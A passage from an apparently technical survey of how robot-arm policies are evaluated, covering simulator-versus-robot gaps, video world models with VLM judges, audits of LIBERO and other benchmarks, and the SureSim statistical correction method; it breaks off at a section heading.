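Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in five of the six comparisons and equal in the sixth, where the policy rarely succeeded. Each policy had 15 physical trials per task, so 14 points is about two trials. The size of the error is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear, since an unbiased simulator would underestimate real success in all five cases only about 3% of the time.

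The unfamiliar look of simulated images may explain why the figures were too low. In *SO-101 Bench* the error went the other way.

Scoring rules also affect the success rate. Kim and colleagues observed that the π policies sometimes picked up the object and then put it down before the trial ended. This counts as a success if the trial stops at the first moment of success, but as a failure if only the final state is scored. π0 also opened and closed its gripper on objects more than four times on average before it succeeded, so a shorter time limit would probably have lowered its success rate more than that of a policy that usually succeeds on the first attempt.

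### Failures for different reasons

A policy can reach similar success rates in the simulator and on the robot for different reasons. In X2Real's spoon task, the policy succeeded every time on the robot and 80% of the time in the simulator. On the robot it picked up the spoon at the first attempt, but in the simulator it succeeded mostly because it could try again. It needed many attempts in nearly every simulated trial, and in one that X Square Robot describes it tried ten times.

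In the company's task of putting glasses on a shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of trials on the robot and in none in the simulator. When the simulated robot placed the glasses badly, their legs sometimes folded, and the policy had never encountered folded glasses in training. A small difference in gripping, which a second attempt could make up for in the spoon task, made success impossible here. This probably accounts for much of the fall in the correlation from 0.96 to 0.74.

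The team behind *A Practical Recipe* tried to measure whether policies fail for the same reasons in both settings. For each policy they compared its success rate S under one kind of change with its best and worst rates over all the kinds:

sensitivity = (best − S) / (best − worst)

If a policy succeeds in 60% of trials with changed lighting, 50% with changed positions, 55% with reworded instructions and 40% with new objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. These are the averages over the five policies:

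| Setting | Lighting and image quality | Positions | Wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on positions first, although new objects caused more trouble on the robot. The measure also does not show how much success rates vary. Because it always runs from 0 to 1, a policy whose success rates range from 50% to 53% can have the same profile as one whose rates range from 10% to 90%.

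Safety is even harder to judge from a success rate. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 200 simulated household tasks with safety rules separate from the goal. In one group the robot has to put the lid on a container before moving it, and in another it must not knock over the surrounding dishes. A program checks the rules at every step, using the positions and contacts in the simulator. The trial continues after the robot breaks a rule, so the robot can complete the task and still count as unsafe.

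The team's versions of π0 and π0.5, fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations, completed almost the same share of tasks, 32.0% and 31.8%. But π0 broke a safety rule in 23.8% of trials and π0.5 in 17.5%. A simulator that predicted only their success rates, however accurately, would miss this difference in safety.

Policies that had not trained on the benchmark looked safe for a bad reason. They broke no rule in 78% to 83% of trials, but in many of those trials they never touched any of the objects. Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two parts:

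violation rate = share of trials in which the robot touches an object × share of those trials with a violation

The original π0.5 touched something in 41% of trials and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% overall. After fine-tuning, it touched something in 84% of trials and broke a rule in 21% of those, or about 17.5% overall. The overall rate fell only slightly because the robot touched things in many more trials, although it was far less likely to break a rule when it did.

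The team scored the same rules on a physical Franka arm and describes the agreement with the simulator as partial. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, which may explain some of the disagreement. Policies also broke safety rules on the real arm, which supports using the simulator to find dangerous behaviour before running a policy on hardware. Partial agreement is not enough to predict how often a particular robot will knock over a glass, so a developer would have to count those accidents on the robot itself.

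## Testing robots inside learned video simulators

To test in a physics simulator whether a robot knocks over glasses, someone has to model the glasses, give them weight and friction, and set them on a simulated table. Learned video simulators, or world models, don't require this work because they learn from recordings of robots how a scene changes when the robot acts. Several groups now run whole trials inside them and compare the results with those of physical trials.

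### A trial made of generated images

Take the can and the bowl again:

1. The robot's cameras photograph the table. These are the only real images in the trial.
2. The policy computes a short run of actions from the images and the written instruction.
3. The video model takes the recent images and those actions, and generates the images the cameras would show as the arm moves.
4. The policy receives the generated images as if they came from the cameras and computes its next actions. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until time runs out.
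5. A person or a second model watches the finished video and decides whether the can ended up in the bowl.

Many policies also need the angles of the arm's joints. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) calculates them by adding up the movements the policy commands, which assumes that the arm always gets where the policy sends it. A real arm pulling on a stuck drawer does not, so *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains its network to predict the joint positions along with the images.

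A new scene in a learned video simulator needs one photograph per camera, whereas PolaRiS's scanned scenes need a video of the room and a 3D model of every object. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) reports that video models can show soft objects deforming, which physics engines do poorly.

However, once the gripper hides the can, the next image depends on whatever the recent ones show, so objects can vanish, change shape or appear from nowhere. Mistakes also build up, because each generated image becomes part of the input for the next. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared generated videos with real ones over 40 seconds, using a standard measure of pixel-by-pixel agreement in which higher scores are better. One general-purpose video generator fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 6.9 in the last eight. Another, which the team had given a memory of the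 first image and of earlier stretches of the video, fell only from 19.8 to 17.4.

Part of the trouble is that these networks usually learn to continue real images, but during a trial they have to continue images they generated themselves. Jeon and colleagues train their network partly on its own slightly faulty images, so that it learns to carry on from them. They also train it on real recordings to keep the link between an action and its effect correct.

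### Gemini Robotics policies in a video model

For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the general video generator Veo 2 with robot recordings. It tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The 80 test cases varied the objects' positions, the background and the wording of the instruction, which was sometimes misspelled or in another language. Each trial lasted eight seconds, and people judged the videos. Including later tests with altered scenes, the comparison took more than 1,600 physical trials.

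The video model ranked the eight versions accurately. The success rates it predicted rose in line with the real ones but were lower, probably because it simulated contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

The team also changed the scenes by using an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then set up the same scenes physically. For the strongest policy, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar objects most. The Pearson correlation was 0.86, but this figure is rough because it rests on only a handful of conditions. In the videos, the policy reached for a banana when told to put a pink brush in the bowl, which suggests why the unfamiliar objects were hard. When the team compared several policies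 on unfamiliar objects, all of them did so badly that there was little difference between them for the video model to predict.

Video models are particularly attractive for testing situations that are too dangerous to try first on a real robot. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. These examples show that the method can find real hazards, but not how many it misses.

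### From one table to RoboArena's many scenes

A useful video model can be quite small. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a separate model for each task on about 600 short recordings of a person controlling the robot to play with the objects. One person collected the recordings for each task in about six hours. Each model runs at 15 images per second on a single consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes.

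They tested four kinds of policy, including half-trained versions, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile of small pieces into a tray. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the simulator and on the robot. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, although simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on all but the block task. Including half-trained versions makes policies easier to rank, as it did for SIMPLER, but physics engines handle rope and loose piles badly.

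RoboWorld covers many more scenes. Jeon and colleagues trained their video model on recordings from the DROID robot platform, then started the simulated trials from the opening images of RoboArena's physical trials. They ran eight policies in the model for a total of 4,186 trials of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, scored the videos, and the average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

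The run took about 100 hours of computing on H100 data-centre GPUs. The trials add up to about 35 hours of robot time, so each GPU simulated the robot at roughly a third of real speed. Habitat's 405 navigation trials, by comparison, took under a minute. The simulator saves labour compared with physical tests, because nobody has to set out the objects or watch the arm.

The 0.989 correlation with leaderboard scores is strong even with only eight policies, with a 95% interval of about 0.94 to 0.998. Because those scores come from votes between pairs of policies, the correlation supports using RoboWorld to rank policies but doesn't show how often any of them would succeed.

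### Who judges the videos

The judge sees only the video, which may be wrong. If a can dissolves as the gripper touches it, a judge who records a failure blames the policy for the simulator's mistake.

Jeon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o score each video from 0 to 5. A success earns 5. A near miss earns 4, as does a video that breaks down while the robot is handling the object. A breakdown at the moment of contact earns 3, an approach without contact 2, a breakdown during the approach 1 and anything else 0. The choice of judge and scale affects the agreement with RoboArena:

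| Judge | Pearson, 0–5 score | Pearson, plain success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.989 | 0.901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 | 0.876 |

With eight policies, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.901 is about 0.54 to 0.98, so the finer scale's advantage is plausible but not certain. If the team chose that scale after seeing these results, its correlation of 0.989 is somewhat too high.

On about 100 videos that people also scored, GPT-4o gave roughly one point more on average, and it sometimes gave full marks when nothing in the scene had changed. It saw one image per second, and each trial's score came from its better half, so a robot that put the can in the bowl and later knocked it out could still score 5. If GPT-4o is equally lenient with all policies, their ranking doesn't change, but their success rates become useless for prediction.

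The judge may also miss physical impossibilities that the video model produces. Ma and colleagues asked people to rate thousands of generated trials from over 100 teams in a public contest, mainly on whether each trial ended as the real one had. An off-the-shelf vision-language model's scores for realistic contact had a correlation of −0.11 with these ratings. Ma and colleagues then trained a judge on the human ratings. On a scale of 0 to 3, its score matched the human score exactly for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and was one point off for nearly all the rest. A one-point error can matter, because a 1 means the video had the wrong outcome and a 2 means it had the right one.

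### Tests that resemble the training recordings

Wang, Syed and colleagues drew their 20 starting arrangements from the same distribution as the simulator's training recordings, and ProWorld needs extra training on recordings from the robot and tasks under test. Both results therefore concern familiar situations, where a network can do well without having learned much about how objects behave in general.

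RoboWorld is a harder test because RoboArena's evaluators made up their own scenes and tasks. But RoboArena uses the DROID platform, so the robot and cameras were familiar. Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to look like spacecraft cabins, mine tunnels and other places where robots are hard to test. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the method could work for such places. However, nobody ran the policies in real versions of these places, and a video model whose predictions didn't depend on the surroundings would produce the same result.

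The Gemini Robotics Team has the best reply to this objection, because it rebuilt its edited scenes physically and ran the robot in them.

A related worry is that the policy and the video model may have learned from similar recordings. If those recordings rarely show a wet glass slipping, the policy may grip the glass too loosely and the video model may show it staying in place. The test would then miss the policy's weakness. None of these studies isolates this effect, which would require physical trials on cases that are rare in both training sets.

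### Missed grasps that end in success

Researchers usually record people steering a robot through a task correctly, and they often discard the failures. These recordings repeatedly show a hand closing around an object and the object rising. A network trained on them may therefore generate video of the object rising even when the hand closes a few centimetres to one side.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define optimism bias as the share of trials that should fail in which the model shows a success. They altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing too early or overshooting the object. Automatic judges, checked against human ratings, counted how often 12 model configurations showed the failure. The six that take motor commands, as a policy test requires, did so in only 13% to 49% of cases. These percentages appear to be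 fractions of about 40 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

More training on successful recordings did not help. These are the results for DreamDojo, a robot video model, in two sizes:

| Model | Extra training | Normal tasks completed | Failures shown as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | none | 14% | 48.7% |
| Smaller | successful recordings | 92% | 23.1% |
| Larger | none | 18% | 12.8% |
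| Larger | successful recordings | 92% | 12.8% |

The smaller model's 48.7% may make it look better than it is, because a model that completes only 14% of normal tasks can rarely show a success of any kind. This explanation does not apply to the larger model.

Builders have responded by adding failures to the training data. Wang, Yan and colleagues took successful trials in a physics simulator, replayed them with the arm slightly off course, and kept the runs in which the object stayed down. These made up 10% of the recordings in the final round of training. They then compared simulated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks, and fitted a line through the 12 points. The lines imply these simulated rates:

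| Real success rate | Simulated, without added failures | Simulated, with added failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |

The inflation is worst for weak policies, which miss most often, and the added failures removed much of it. The Pearson correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 because it is insensitive to this kind of error. Two other video models reached correlations of only 0.33 and 0.67 on the same 12 points.

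*DreamTrue* (2026) describes a similar remedy, training on counterfactual cases, which reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The experiment measured this error against a physics simulator rather than a robot, so it supports the remedy but does not show how well the model predicts physical trials.

The Gemini policies scored too low in simulation, so video simulators do not always overestimate success. A policy loses a success when an object dissolves in its gripper and gains one when an object rises without being gripped. The video model and its training data probably determine which error is more common.

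### What nobody recorded

A learned video simulator can include details that nobody chose to model, such as uneven reflections or a passing shadow. These details are in the recordings, and the network learns them if they help it predict the next image. This answers the original form of the objection made by roboticists who followed Brooks, that a simulator contains only what its builder thought mattered.

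People still choose what the simulator contains when they decide what to record and which recordings to keep. A video model reproduces what was common in the recordings, and the habit of discarding failed demonstrations removes the events that a test needs. These omissions are also harder to find than errors in a physics simulator, where an engineer can open the files and see that the plastic bin weighs too much, as it did in *SO-101 Bench*. A video model has no entry for the bin's weight, and it still generates a plausible image when few recordings cover a situation.

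A tester also cannot rely on the model's own confidence. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), which concerns robots that use video models to choose their actions, points out that generative models can be confident even in cases far from their training data. It proposes measuring how well the training data covers the actions in question instead. In the example of the can and the bowl, a tester could start by counting the recordings that show a gripper missing a can.

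## What a high score on a simulated benchmark shows

Many papers on robot arms report a score on a public simulated benchmark without comparing the simulator with a real robot. The researchers train a policy on the benchmark's demonstrations, run its test and compare their score with other researchers' scores. Whether the score is evidence of ability then depends on the benchmark's validity. A benchmark is valid for an ability, such as following instructions, if a high score on it is good evidence that a policy has that ability.

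Validity is separate from predictivity, which is how closely results in the simulator match results on the robot. If a can starts every trial in the same spot, both in the simulator and on a real table, a policy that replays one memorized movement with its cameras off would succeed every time in both places. The simulated score would correctly predict the real one, but it would not show that the policy is able to find the can.

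In June 2026 Jiang and colleagues audited the five most widely reported benchmarks for robot arms, looking for four specific ways in which a score can fail to reflect ability. Ideally they would have trained many policies on the same demonstrations and compared their benchmark rankings with their rankings on a representative set of real tasks, but nobody agrees on such a set, and retraining every policy costs too much. Nor could they rely on checking the benchmarks against one another, because researchers choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods for them.

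### The five benchmarks

- LIBERO has an arm carry out short written instructions at a table, in four suites of ten tasks with 50 trials each.
- CALVIN gives an arm five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes, usually in a scene it did not see in training.
- SimplerEnv is the SIMPLER software used as a public benchmark. The audit used its four tasks for the WidowX arm, each with 24 fixed starting states.
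- RoboCasa covers kitchen tasks in rooms that a program generates.
- RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for two-armed robots and varies the clutter, lighting, background, table height and wording.

LIBERO is by far the most popular simulated benchmark, with 79 new papers reporting results on it in March 2026. *WAMotor* (2026) describes four LIBERO suites: in Spatial, the robot must pick one of several identical objects by its position; in Object, each task has a different object to pick up; in Goal, the scene stays the same but the robot's task changes; and in Long, each task has several steps.

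### A small model that reads no instructions

A policy can score high on LIBERO without understanding instructions, and without a large model or a lot of robot data, though people tend to take a high score as a sign of all three. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a model of about 90 million parameters, against 7 billion for OpenVLA. Their model is a general image-recognition network with a small output network attached. LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed public list, so the model receives the number of the task instead of the instruction and learns what to do for each number.

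| Test | Small model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, new scene | 3.24 of 5 tasks | 4.78 of 5 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, varied scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The small model's LIBERO scores are slightly inflated because the team saved several versions during training and reported whichever did best on the test. The reported versions averaged 97.6%, while the final versions averaged 95.1%. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so any other team can choose its version the same way.

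The zero on SimplerEnv comes from a somewhat different experiment. The standard training data for SimplerEnv are recordings of a real robot with freely worded instructions. A list of task numbers can't represent such instructions, so the team gave the model a component for reading text. The model probably failed because it was trained on real images and tested on simulated ones, a change that LIBERO doesn't involve.

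Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that someone can pass by memorizing the answer key. Passing doesn't prove that a person can drive, though plenty of people who pass can. Similarly, the small model shows that a policy can get the score without understanding language, but not how many of the published models got it that way.

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, found one reason the Object suite is easy. According to its task files, the target object should start anywhere in a 5 cm square. But in the starting states supplied with the benchmark, the target always starts at the same point in six of the ten tasks, and its position varies by less than 2 cm in the other four. Across the suite, the ten targets sit at two places on the table.

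Allada and colleagues then wrote a controller that uses no camera and no instruction. It looks up the task number, moves to the target's average position and grasps. On the only task they tested, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials with the supplied states and in 10 of 30 when they spread the target over the whole square. The same controller succeeded in all 30 when it received the true position, so the new states were not simply harder to handle. They do not claim that trained policies exploit the flaw.

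### Records that may be noise

When a new policy scores higher than the old record, the gain may be chance. Checking this properly requires the outcome of every trial. Let b be the number of starting states where only the new policy succeeds, and c the number where only the old one does. A standard test computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and counts the gain as significant if z is above about 1.64, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm. Papers usually publish only averages. These fix b − c, the number of extra successes, but leave b + c open.

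Jiang and colleagues realized that the averages still set limits. The sum b + c is smallest if the new policy succeeds everywhere the old one did. It is largest if the two policies never fail on the same state. Suppose the record on a LIBERO suite is 97%, which means 15 failures in 500 trials:

| New score | Extra successes | Highest possible z | Lowest possible z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
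| 97.4% | 2 | 1.41 | 0.38 | No, whatever the trials show |
| 98.0% | 5 | 2.24 | 1.00 | Averages cannot settle it |
| 98.6% | 8 | 2.83 | 1.71 | Yes, whatever the trials show |

(The audit's full method also separates the trials by task, which hardly changes these values.)

By this standard, only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO and 19.7% on SimplerEnv were provably significant, compared with 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. SimplerEnv's four WidowX tasks have only 96 trials in total. The best result on them in the audit, 97.9%, is two successes better than the 95.8% of X-VLA, a well-known model, and a difference of two successes can never be significant.

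Most of the other LIBERO records are unproven rather than false, and publishing the trial results could settle many of them. The comparison between benchmarks is also a little unfair to LIBERO. Fewer people have reported results on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, so the scores there are further apart, and larger gaps are easier to prove. On the other hand, the audit relied on each paper's own statement of the previous record, and the calculation leaves out random variation between training runs.

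### Tests drawn from a narrow range

After years of work on one benchmark, policies may fit its peculiarities. Jiang and colleagues separated two ways this can happen. Policies might fit the exact starting states in the test or the narrow range those states come from.

To check whether policies had memorized the particular test sample, researchers drew new LIBERO starting states from the same generator and ran three policies 10,000 times each. Success rates changed by less than one percentage point. On CALVIN, new sequences of instructions changed the average number of tasks completed by at most 0.11 out of five. The policies therefore do not seem to have memorized the sample.

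The narrow range was a bigger problem. During CALVIN's training the blocks can start anywhere within a certain area, but in the test they always start in the same places. The team moved them around within the training area and changed nothing else:

| Policy | Official block positions | Varied block positions |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 of 5 | 3.14 of 5 |
| GR-1 | 3.24 of 5 | 2.50 of 5 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 of 5 | 1.87 of 5 |

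X-VLA completed all five instructions in 71% of the official sequences and in 46% of the varied ones. Some of the new positions may be harder to reach, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop. The three policies ranked in the same order on both sets, although the best one's score fell the most.

The ranking of policies was less stable on SimplerEnv. The official stacking task asks for a green block on a yellow one. Jiang and colleagues reversed the colours, put the blocks on top of other blocks, or moved the blocks and the arm to random starting positions, all of which occur in the training recordings. X-VLA fell from 60% to 31% when the blocks stood on other blocks, while CogACT-Base, a weaker policy, stayed at about 21%. They suggest that strong policies had learned to treat every block as if it sat on the table, because one fixed camera makes height hard to judge. That is plausible,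 but blocks higher up may also just be harder to see.

### Training beside the test

SIMPLER was meant for policies trained on real recordings, but the public SimplerEnv leaderboard has no rule about where the training data come from.

Jiang and colleagues made full use of this freedom. For each of the four tasks, a script with access to the simulator performed the task 120 times, starting within a few millimetres of the official test positions. They trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy on each set of 120 runs. Together the four policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials (94.8%). X-VLA, which has 900 million parameters and was trained on a wide range of real and simulated data, succeeded in 92 (95.8%).

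The small policies' score looks the same as X-VLA's on a leaderboard, though nobody would think the small policies are nearly as capable. The team adjusted its scripts specifically to show that such a score was possible. Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks to restrict the training data or make entrants report how close their data are to the test.

Even when models share a training set, their ranking can depend on the benchmark's training rules. RoboTwin 2.0 lets researchers train on tidy scenes only, or on tidy and varied scenes together. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for both options. After mixed training, the model Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8% of trials in varied scenes and the model π0.5 in 76.8%. After training on tidy scenes only, Fast-WAM succeeded in 1.9% and π0.5 in 47.9%.

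### Moving the objects and changing the task

Two projects from October 2025 tested LIBERO's scores by altering its scenes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, complained that LIBERO tests policies on exactly the tasks they trained on, with shifts in the objects' positions that people can hardly see. They changed one thing at a time. These are the average success rates on the Goal suite:

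| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Objects look different | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Instruction reworded | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Surroundings replaced | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| Objects moved | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| New task made of familiar parts | 0% | 0% | about 0% |

The good results with reworded instructions were misleading. When the team replaced an instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the dressing with a tin of soup, it made the same movement and picked up the soup.

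In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 10,030 generated variations of seven kinds. π0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% when the camera position changed and to 7% when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did almost as well on the Object suite with no instruction at all. When Fei and colleagues told the robot to fetch a different object in the same scene, it usually went for the original one, and its success rate dropped almost to zero.

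Jiang and colleagues consider such tests inconclusive evidence of overfitting. The changed scenes lie outside the training data, so a drop in performance may only mean that the policy generalizes poorly. A policy trained on only one camera view of the table cannot be expected to handle another, and some of Fei's camera shifts are large. The audit therefore kept its own changes within the range of the training data.

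The objection matters for explaining a low score, but much less for interpreting a high one. A policy that scores 97% on LIBERO and drops to zero after the objects move does not generalize, so its high score is not evidence of general ability. The objection also has little force against the experiments with missing or meaningless instructions, because a robot that does the task without an instruction cannot have needed to understand one. Together with the small model's results, these experiments suggest that some leading models of 2025 did take the shortcut.

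Newer models do better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus without any extra training. It notes that the kinds of variation differ in difficulty, so the gap between the two scores is not enough to identify the cause. Liang and colleagues' CogACT2, from November 2026, reaches 99.4% on LIBERO, 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 63.2% on LIBERO-PRO. The LIBERO-PRO score is an average over four kinds of change: new-looking objects, reworded instructions, moved objects and changed tasks. If CogACT2 handles the first two almost perfectly, as the 2025 models did, it succeeds on average only about a quarter of the time on the other two.

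Training on varied scenes explains some of the progress. When Fei and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a different starting pose.

### How much of this is the simulator's fault

Tests narrow enough to allow shortcuts existed before robot benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues describe one in which programs answered questions about photographs. A program that said "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, without using the picture. A physical benchmark with a fixed list of tasks on a fixed table could have the same flaw.

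Simulation makes some problems worse. Only a simulator can put a tin of soup at exactly the same point 50 times, whereas a person would miss by a few millimetres. A script in a simulator can also produce training demonstrations close to the test conditions with almost no effort.

LIBERO has two of Donoho's three ingredients of a common task, public training data and competitors, but it has no referee with hidden test data. A referee could run every policy on the same starting states, publish the outcome of each trial, accept one version per team and enforce a rule about training data. That would solve most of the problems with unproven record scores and with training on data too similar to the test.

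Scores can also change when someone else runs the test. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInsight II*, reran released navigation models under one setup. The models' original papers reported success rates of 60.5% for JanusVLN and 58.6% for a rival, RynnBrain-Nav. In the rerun, both scored 57.3%. The team suspects that small differences in software, image processing and collision handling caused the changes.

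Hiding the test data would not be enough by itself. When Jiang and colleagues redrew the LIBERO states, they in effect created a hidden test from the same generator, and the scores barely changed. Hidden trials also have to differ from the public ones in ways that matter, as in the Habitat challenges, where the agents entered buildings they had never seen.

### The makers' purposes and other people's repairs

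LIBERO's developers can fairly answer that they built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should carry knowledge from the old ones to the new. The original paper, *LIBERO* (2023), describes it this way, as does a dissertation that includes the work, *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025). Researchers who train on all ten tasks of a suite at once and test on the same ten use only part of the benchmark. LIBERO also came with a program that can generate an unlimited number of new tasks, so an organizer could use it to build a hidden test.

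*CALVIN* (2021) was likewise hard when it appeared. The paper reported poor results for its own baseline and presented them as a sign that much work remained.

Outside groups have produced most of the repairs to LIBERO. Allada and colleagues released unofficial corrected starting states for the Object suite. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another set of robustness tests. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts the robot from more than 2,000 situations in which a policy had already made a mistake, such as knocking over a bowl. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a model called Wan2-Policy beat GR00T N1.5 by 14 points, but it was 5 points behind when starting after a mistake.

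Jiang and colleagues advise benchmark designers to vary objects and scenes widely and to say in advance how large a gain counts as progress. They still recommend the existing benchmarks for debugging and for comparing a policy with its earlier versions.

RoboTwin 2.0 did well in the audit, but it can still overstate how well a policy follows instructions. Liang and colleagues kept the benchmark's starting scenes fixed and changed only the instructions, for example by naming a different object or stacking order. CogACT2 succeeded in 95.3% of the ordinary trials and 61.2% of the trials with new instructions. In the tasks that specified a stacking order, it succeeded in 10.8%.

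## Correcting simulated results with a few physical trials

A tester with both a simulator and a robot can combine their results. A thousand simulated trials give a precise success rate that may be wrong for the robot. Forty physical trials have no such bias, but their result can easily be off by 15 percentage points. If the tester repeats the forty physical trials in the simulator, the difference between the two sets of results shows how far off the simulator is, and the tester can use it to correct the success rate from the thousand simulated trials.

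*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, published in October 2025, presents a method of this kind called SureSim. It applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique from 2023 for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many machine predictions. For example, astronomers can classify a few galaxies by eye as spiral or non-spiral, have a program classify many more, and use the galaxies classified both ways to correct the program's count. In SureSim, physical trials are the trustworthy measurements and simulated trials are the predictions.

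### A worked estimate

The tester draws n setups at random, for example 40 positions of the can and the bowl, and runs the policy on each of them in both places. The simulator then runs N further setups alone. The estimate is

estimate = average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

Suppose the robot succeeds in 24 of the 40 pairs and the simulator in 28. The average difference is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. If another 1,000 simulated trials average 0.72, the estimate is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62.

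The same sum can be written as 0.60 + (0.72 − 0.70). The simulated policy did slightly worse on the 40 paired setups than on the other 1,000, so those 40 were probably a little harder than usual, and the robot's 60% is a little too low. A constant bias in the simulator cancels out because it shifts both simulated averages by the same amount.

### When the simulator makes the estimate worse

The correction itself is uncertain because it comes from only 40 pairs. Let Y be the real result of a trial and f the simulated one. By the usual normal approximation, the standard error of the estimate is

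√[Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N]

The robot's 40 trials alone have a standard error of 0.077. Whether the simulator improves on that depends on how often the two outcomes differ on the same setup:

| | 6 disagreements | 14 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 23 | 19 |
| Only the simulated trial succeeds | 5 | 9 |
| Only the physical trial succeeds | 1 | 5 |
| Both fail | 11 | 7 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.061 | 0.093 |
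| Physical trials alone with the same precision | 65 | 28 |

In both columns the robot succeeds 24 times and the simulator 28, so the estimate is 0.62 either way. When the two disagree on 6 trials, using the simulator adds the equivalent of 25 physical trials. Above about 10 disagreements it makes the estimate less precise, so with 14 it would be better to ignore the simulator. With 6 disagreements, even an unlimited number of simulated trials would lower the standard error only from 0.061 to 0.059.

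With many simulated trials, the method helps only if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y). Expanding the first term gives Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(Y, f), so the condition is

Cov(Y, f) > Var(f) / 2

Half the variance of the simulated results is 0.105. The covariance is above this threshold in the first column, at 0.155, and below it in the second, at 0.055. If real and simulated results have equal variance, exceeding the threshold requires a correlation above 0.5 between the outcomes of single trials.

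The condition is hard to meet for very good policies. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time, Var(Y) is only 0.0475, so an unbiased simulator has to give the wrong outcome in fewer than about one trial in 20.

### Intervals that hold for small samples

The normal approximation can give intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few dozen trials. SureSim instead uses a procedure by the statisticians Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which requires only that every score lie within known limits. It tests each possible average m with an imaginary bet. A gambler who thinks the true average is below m stakes a fraction λ of the money before each result Z, and the money is then multiplied by

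1 − λ(Z − m)

If m is the true average, the bet is fair, and the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by ten. The procedure rejects any m for which the money grows that much, and the remaining values form a 90% interval. A second gambler bets that the average is above m, and the two share the starting money.

When the procedure tests m = 0.9 with λ = 0.5 on the robot's 24 successes and 16 failures, each success multiplies the first gambler's money by 0.95 and each failure multiplies it by 1.45. The gambler's initial half unit grows to about 56, so the procedure rejects 0.9. At m = 0.6 the same gambler loses money, and 0.6 stays in the interval.

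To include the simulated results, SureSim lists one number for every setup. A setup that ran only in simulation contributes its simulated score. A paired setup contributes its simulated score plus (n + N)/n times the real-minus-simulated difference. The average of the list is the estimate, and the betting procedure puts an interval around it. A more cautious version reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval based on the physical trials alone, in case the simulator is useless.

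### SureSim on a robot arm

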